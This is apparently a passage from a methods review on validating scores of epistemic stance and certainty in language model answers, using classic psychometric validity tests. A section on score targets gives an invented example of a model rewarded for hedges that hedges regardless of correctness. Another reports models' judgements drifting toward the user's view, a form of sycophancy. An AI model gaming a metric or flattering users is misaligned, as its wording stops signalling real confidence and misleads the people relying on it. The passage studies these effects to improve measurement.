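Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model of differences between people doesn't justify causal conclusions about changes within one person. Likewise, a score may rank eight language models correctly by their average certainty but fail to distinguish a firm answer from a doubtful one by the same model.

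Some psychologists of the 1950s wanted to do without hidden attributes. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal by Spiker and McCandless to replace validation with a list of the other variables that each test predicts. A stance researcher could similarly define "hedge rate" as the number of words from a published list per 100 words of text. This definition is enough if the researcher concludes only that model A used the listed words twice as often as model B, and if the program counts correctly.

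Cronbach and Meehl reply that people who use tests need predictions about new situations, for which nobody has yet calculated a correlation. The same is true of stance, since hardly anyone cares about twelve particular words for their own sake. A paper that then calls model A "more cautious" makes a claim that the definition can't support.

### Does the score cover every part of stance?

To test coverage, a researcher can take a plain claim and change one part of its stance at a time.

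| Part | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Creatine improved memory. | Creatine may have improved memory. |
| Source | Creatine improved memory. | The manufacturer says creatine improved memory. |
| Scope | Creatine improved memory in adults. | Creatine improved memory in men over 70. |
| Limits | Creatine improved memory. | Creatine improved memory, but the trial had only 12 participants. |

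A score for "epistemic stance" fails if it is the same for both versions in any row. Giving the score a narrower name may be enough to fix this. For example, a hedge count misses the last two changes completely, but that would not matter if its author called it a measure of hedging.

Changes in individual features can also cancel out in the total. Suppose an editor removes "may" from a claim and adds "in men over 70". If each phrase counts for one point, the total stays the same even though the claim is now firmer and narrower.

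Researchers sometimes drop items from a scale because they don't correlate with the rest. This raises *internal consistency*, the degree to which the items of a test correlate with each other, but it could easily make a stance score worse. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that correlated items support a measure only if the theory implies they should correlate. No theory of stance implies that careful writers must hedge and narrow their claims at the same time. If a researcher dropped scope restrictors because they were unrelated to hedges, the scale would be more internally consistent but would no longer measure whether writers narrow their claims.

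### When is agreement evidence of validity?

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Agreement between two methods is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar, and of validity (*convergent* evidence) when they are very different. Agreement between two coders who apply the same grammatical rules, as in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, is close to the reliability end, as is agreement between two model judges with the same prompt. A judge's agreement with readers who have never seen the prompt is stronger evidence of validity.

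Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that even agreement between a model judge and people can mislead, because the model may rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the attribute. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

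As with length, whether this shared habit is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If technical vocabulary leads both readers and a judge to rate an answer as more confident, the judge's score is accurate for perceived certainty but wrong for encoded commitment.

Pita's remedy is *grain calibration*. The researcher breaks the construct into parts, has the judge score each part and quote the words that support the score, and combines the scores by a published rule. A judge scoring certainty might have to quote the hedge, name the claim it applies to and say whose doubt it expresses. This would make many mistakes easy to find, such as counting a hedge that applies only to a side remark.

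But a quotation doesn't prove that the quoted words determined the judge's score. Pita raises the same objection to models' step-by-step explanations, which can give reasons the models didn't use. A researcher can test the quotation's role directly by replacing the quoted hedge with a plain statement and asking for a new score. If the judge still rates the claim as doubtful, something else was responsible for the score.

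Getting the same scores repeatedly does little to show that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used a consultation on AI regulation in which 348 organisations and individuals both answered a survey and submitted a text. A large Qwen model rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The ratings were almost identical over five runs, with reliability above 0.99, but their correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

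Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't conclude that the model misread the texts. The prompt asked how prominent a concern was in a public document, while the survey asked how strong the concern was. Business associations, in particular, expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey. A model's hedges could differ from its internal confidence for a similar reason, since wording depends partly on genre and audience. Having people rate the same texts would help distinguish a misreading by the model from a real difference between text and survey.

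A certainty score should pass only if it matches readers' judgments of certainty clearly better than a simple word count does. If both match them equally well, the more elaborate score adds nothing that its users can detect.

### Certainty or politeness?

A score also needs *discriminant* evidence, which shows that it doesn't measure some other attribute instead. Campbell and Fiske point out that too high a correlation with a measure of a different attribute can count against a test. In one old dataset on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as scored by a word-association test. The ratings reflected the method, or a general opinion of the child, far more than courtesy.

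They propose measuring several attributes by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Different methods of measuring the same attribute should correlate well, and better than measures of different attributes do, even when those share a method. The attributes should also be related in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three attributes.

The numbers below come from an invented example in which word lists, a model judge and groups of people score 500 answers for certainty and politeness. Different people rate each attribute. Certainty is reversed and called tentativeness so that the correlations are positive. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

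| | List: tentative | List: polite | Judge: tentative | Judge: polite | People: tentative | People: polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List: tentative | (1.00) | | | | | |
| List: polite | 0.62 | (1.00) | | | | |
| Judge: tentative | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.95) | | | |
| Judge: polite | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.95) | | |
| People: tentative | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| People: polite | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

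The hedge list correlates about equally with people's ratings of tentativeness (0.35) and politeness (0.38). It is no better at detecting tentativeness than politeness, so it fails as a measure of tentativeness, even though it is perfectly reliable and the 0.35 might pass for modest evidence of validity on its own. The correlation of 0.62 between the two word lists suggests why, since words like "could" and "perhaps" might appear on both.

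The judge does much better. Its tentativeness score correlates at 0.60 with people's ratings of tentativeness and at 0.28 with their ratings of politeness. It also correlates at 0.45 with the judge's own politeness score, while the corresponding correlation among people is 0.30, so the judge may mix up the two attributes slightly more than people do. Some of that gap comes from noise in the human ratings. Corrected for unreliability, the correlations are 0.47 for the judge and 0.38 for people. In an extended version of the method, the psychologist Marsh and his co-authors use latent correlations, which allow for random error from the start.

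Cronbach and Meehl suggest using such correlations to set rough limits on how much of a score's variance reflects the construct. The squared correlation with a relevant measure gives a tentative minimum. The squared correlation with an irrelevant measure gives the share that must reflect something else, and subtracting it from 1 gives the maximum. For the hedge list, the minimum is 0.35², or 12 per cent, and the maximum is 1 − 0.38², or 86 per cent. This range is so wide that a single study of this kind gives little information about how much of the variance reflects tentativeness. The maximum also holds only if politeness is no part of tentativeness, which a linguist might dispute.

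Researchers also need to test whether length, formality and topic affect the score. To test formality, they can compare "creatine's good for your memory" with "creatine is beneficial to memory". To test topic, they can use the same sentence frame for claims about tea, tax and football. The score fails if it changes as much between these versions as when "is" becomes "may be".

Factor analysis, a statistical search for a few hidden variables behind many scores, is weaker evidence than it seems that a score measures stance. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the apparent capabilities found in earlier analyses of benchmark scores were often proxies for model size. Raw counts of hedges, sources and caveats could mislead in a similar way, because they all tend to rise with the length of an answer. The analysis could then find one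 strong "stance factor" that is mostly word count.

### One feature in two constructs

*Conversational receptiveness* is language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* scores a text from 0 to 4 on each of ten features. Five raise the total score: hedging, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective, framing things positively and inviting the other person to say more. The other five, including insults and flat contradiction, lower it. The weights come from a regression on people's ratings of 2,860 texts, in which hedging had a weight of +0.107. In a regression on certainty ratings, hedging would presumably have a negative weight.

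The total score is a poor measure of certainty. The maximum of 4 points for hedging adds 0.428 to the score, while one point each for agreement, acknowledgement and inviting a reply adds 0.426 (0.117 + 0.130 + 0.179). Take an invented reply: "I see why you were angry, and we both want this fixed. What did she say afterwards? You were wrong to shout." It contains no hedges and gives a firm verdict, but it could score about as high as a reply full of "maybe" and "it seems".

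There is moderate evidence that the rubric measures receptiveness. In cross-validation, which tests the weights on texts not used to set them, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for a word-counting package.

The discriminant evidence is harder to interpret. On replies to moral questions, the receptiveness score correlated at 0.64 with a score for *social sycophancy*, which includes behaviour such as validation and excessive positivity. That is higher than its correlation with people's ratings of receptiveness, a pattern Campbell and Fiske warn about. But the comparison is rough, because the two correlations come from different texts and model judges produced both the receptiveness and sycophancy scores.

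*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* argues that the sycophancy measures are at fault, and supports this with an experiment in which a model rewrote human replies to be more receptive while still telling the user that they were in the wrong. A second model judged that 97.9 per cent of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply.

The experiment can't separate receptiveness from tentativeness, though. The rewriting followed a framework that recommends hedging, and the check could accept a softened verdict as unchanged, so the rewrites may have sounded less certain than the originals. A clearer test would compare two kinds of rewrite, one that adds only hedges and one that adds only acknowledgement. If readers find both more receptive but only the hedged version less certain, they are distinguishing the two attributes, and a good pair of scores should do so too.

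Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another also includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one but not the other that a test measures it. Similarly, a study showing that hedges make people more willing to listen would support a receptiveness score, but it would not be evidence that hedges measure doubt.

### Changing only the certainty

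In a *minimal pair*, two texts differ in one respect. To test a certainty score, a researcher might compare "the toy is in the blue box" with "the toy may be in the blue box". The second sentence should score lower. The score fails the test if the less certain sentence in such pairs often scores the same or higher.

The sentence pairs should include statements that express doubt without a listed hedge, such as "the toy is in the blue box or the green one", and expressions whose strength people tend to misjudge. "The toy must be in the blue box" sounds emphatic, but it suggests that the speaker inferred where the toy is without seeing it, and many people find it weaker than "the toy is in the blue box". A list that counts "must" as a booster would rank it as stronger.

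In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) built 150 short stories that could supply such pairs. In one story, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. The story alone therefore determines which wording is appropriate.

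Li and colleagues had eight open-weight models choose between the expressions. Besides ordinary accuracy, they calculated *paired accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly in both versions of the story.

| Model | Accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

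Random guessing would give a paired accuracy of 25 per cent. Qwen2-7B scored far below that because it mostly gave the same answer to both versions, and so was right about half the time without responding to the difference. These models date from 2024, and the task was to choose words, not to score a text. But the result is a good reason to use paired scoring when testing a judge, since a judge that rates every text as fairly certain may look accurate on a collection of fairly certain texts.

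Pairs that keep certainty fixed are just as important. A researcher can swap "may" for "might", add a neutral fact or change the topic, and the score should hardly change. A judge's result on real changes in certainty is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate, and Belem and colleagues measured both.

### Does the same score mean the same thing everywhere?

Measurement invariance becomes easier to test if we write the relation between score and certainty as a line, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each group of texts:

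score = *a* + *b* × certainty + error

The groups could be languages, genres or the models that wrote the texts. Suppose English and Japanese answers both have a true certainty of 50, and *b* is 0.6 in both languages, but *a* is 20 in English and 5 in Japanese. The average scores will be 50 for English and 35 for Japanese, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the Japanese answers are less certain. Changes within each language can still be compared, because a 10-point rise in certainty raises the score by 6 points in both. If *b* also differs, changes can't be compared either.

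Researchers cannot observe true certainty, so they have to use readers' ratings instead, and readers in two languages may use the rating scale differently. Researchers can check this by including sentences with stated percentages, such as "there is a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is closed", in each language. If Japanese and English readers rate these sentences alike, a difference in their ratings of hedged sentences is more likely to come from the hedges. The score fails if answers from different groups receive clearly different scores even though readers rate them equally.

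Changing the judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing the language. Pita describes studies in which GPT-4 coded comments for moral themes. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each theme, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as appeals to authority. When given one prompt that listed all the themes, it marked far too many. Researchers who compare scores from two papers should therefore check that the prompts were the same, or rescore a sample of texts with both prompts.

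### What happens when the score becomes a target?

Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test still works as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. To check a stance score in the same way, one could reward a model for scoring high and then see whether outcomes that played no part in the reward also improve.

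In an invented example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a developer wants the model to be appropriately cautious and rewards it for using hedges.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 30 | 90 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 10 | 88 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 75% | 51% |

The number of hedged answers rose from 40 to 178 after the training. Before the training, a hedge was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, but now it gives almost no indication of whether the answer is right. The count has failed as a measure of appropriate caution, though it may still be an accurate record of the wording, because the answers do contain more hedges. Anyone testing whether a score has been gamed therefore has to specify which interpretation of the score they are testing.

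Training on one score can also change properties that the score doesn't include. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, the researchers told two models to be more receptive and measured whether their judgements moved towards the user. On their scale, 0.5 means it makes no difference whether the model hears the story from the user's perspective or in a neutral third-person version. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models settled on a judgement first and then reworded it, the scores stayed close to 0.5, and the replies still became much more receptive. Researchers who optimise a certainty score should likewise check whether the answers' content has changed along with the wording.

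### How researchers validate their scores now

Few studies run more than one or two tests of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4 per cent) presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

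A more recent review is closer to stance research because it covers studies that use language models to score text. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) searched eight leading social science journals and found 27 papers with 50 separate measurement tasks. In 39 tasks, the papers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept, usually human labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks, and only one kind of validation for 28 of the other 42.

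The most common weakness was failing to define the concept before testing. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave no definition beyond a word or short phrase. Without a definition of "confidence", the judge and the human raters will each use their own. Their ratings may agree because they share a vague idea of confidence, but the researcher still won't know whether that idea includes forcefulness or politeness.

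Desai and colleagues also found weak standards of comparison. Eight tasks used labels from an off-the-shelf tool, such as a word-counting program, and in six of them nobody had checked how well the tool worked on the task's texts. One study compared its scores with human labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts. A sample of 50 would contain few examples of any rare category, and even 90 per cent agreement would leave a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 96 per cent.

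Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Stance researchers can run some tests of construct validity with much less effort, because a program can produce hundreds of minimal pairs and a judge can score them in minutes.

The table applies the tests to seven published scores. "Only" under coverage means that the score leaves out other parts of stance, which is a fault only if the score is called a measure of stance. "By design" means that the result follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed. A dash means that there is no known attempt to run the test.

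| Score | Coverage | Agreement with other methods | Separation from other attributes | Minimal pairs | Same meaning across groups | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters minus hedges (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Fails: misses unmarked claims | – | Partial: divides by length | – | – | Fails by design: adding "may" lowers it |
| Genuine and performed markers (Bakhshi) | Fails: divergence of zero for a plain overclaim | Human check incomplete | Partial: divides by sentences | – | – | Fails by design: rewards invented evidence |
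| ESFP (Liu and Ren) | Framing only | No human labels | Partial: word limit | – | Not attempted: English only | Fails by design for attribution rate: adding "I think" raises it |
| Assertiveness (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Certainty only, mixed with forcefulness | Passes against human coders | – | – | – | – |
| Three-model panel (Yeh and colleagues) | Certainty only | Passes, with human ratings in the prompt | – | – | – | – |
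| Pairwise judge (Belem and colleagues) | Certainty only | Passes against single raters | Partial: length checks | Passes on real changes, with some false alarms | – | – |
| Generalised conclusions (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Scope only, and misses dropped groups | Coders agree, but with shared rules | – | – | – | – |
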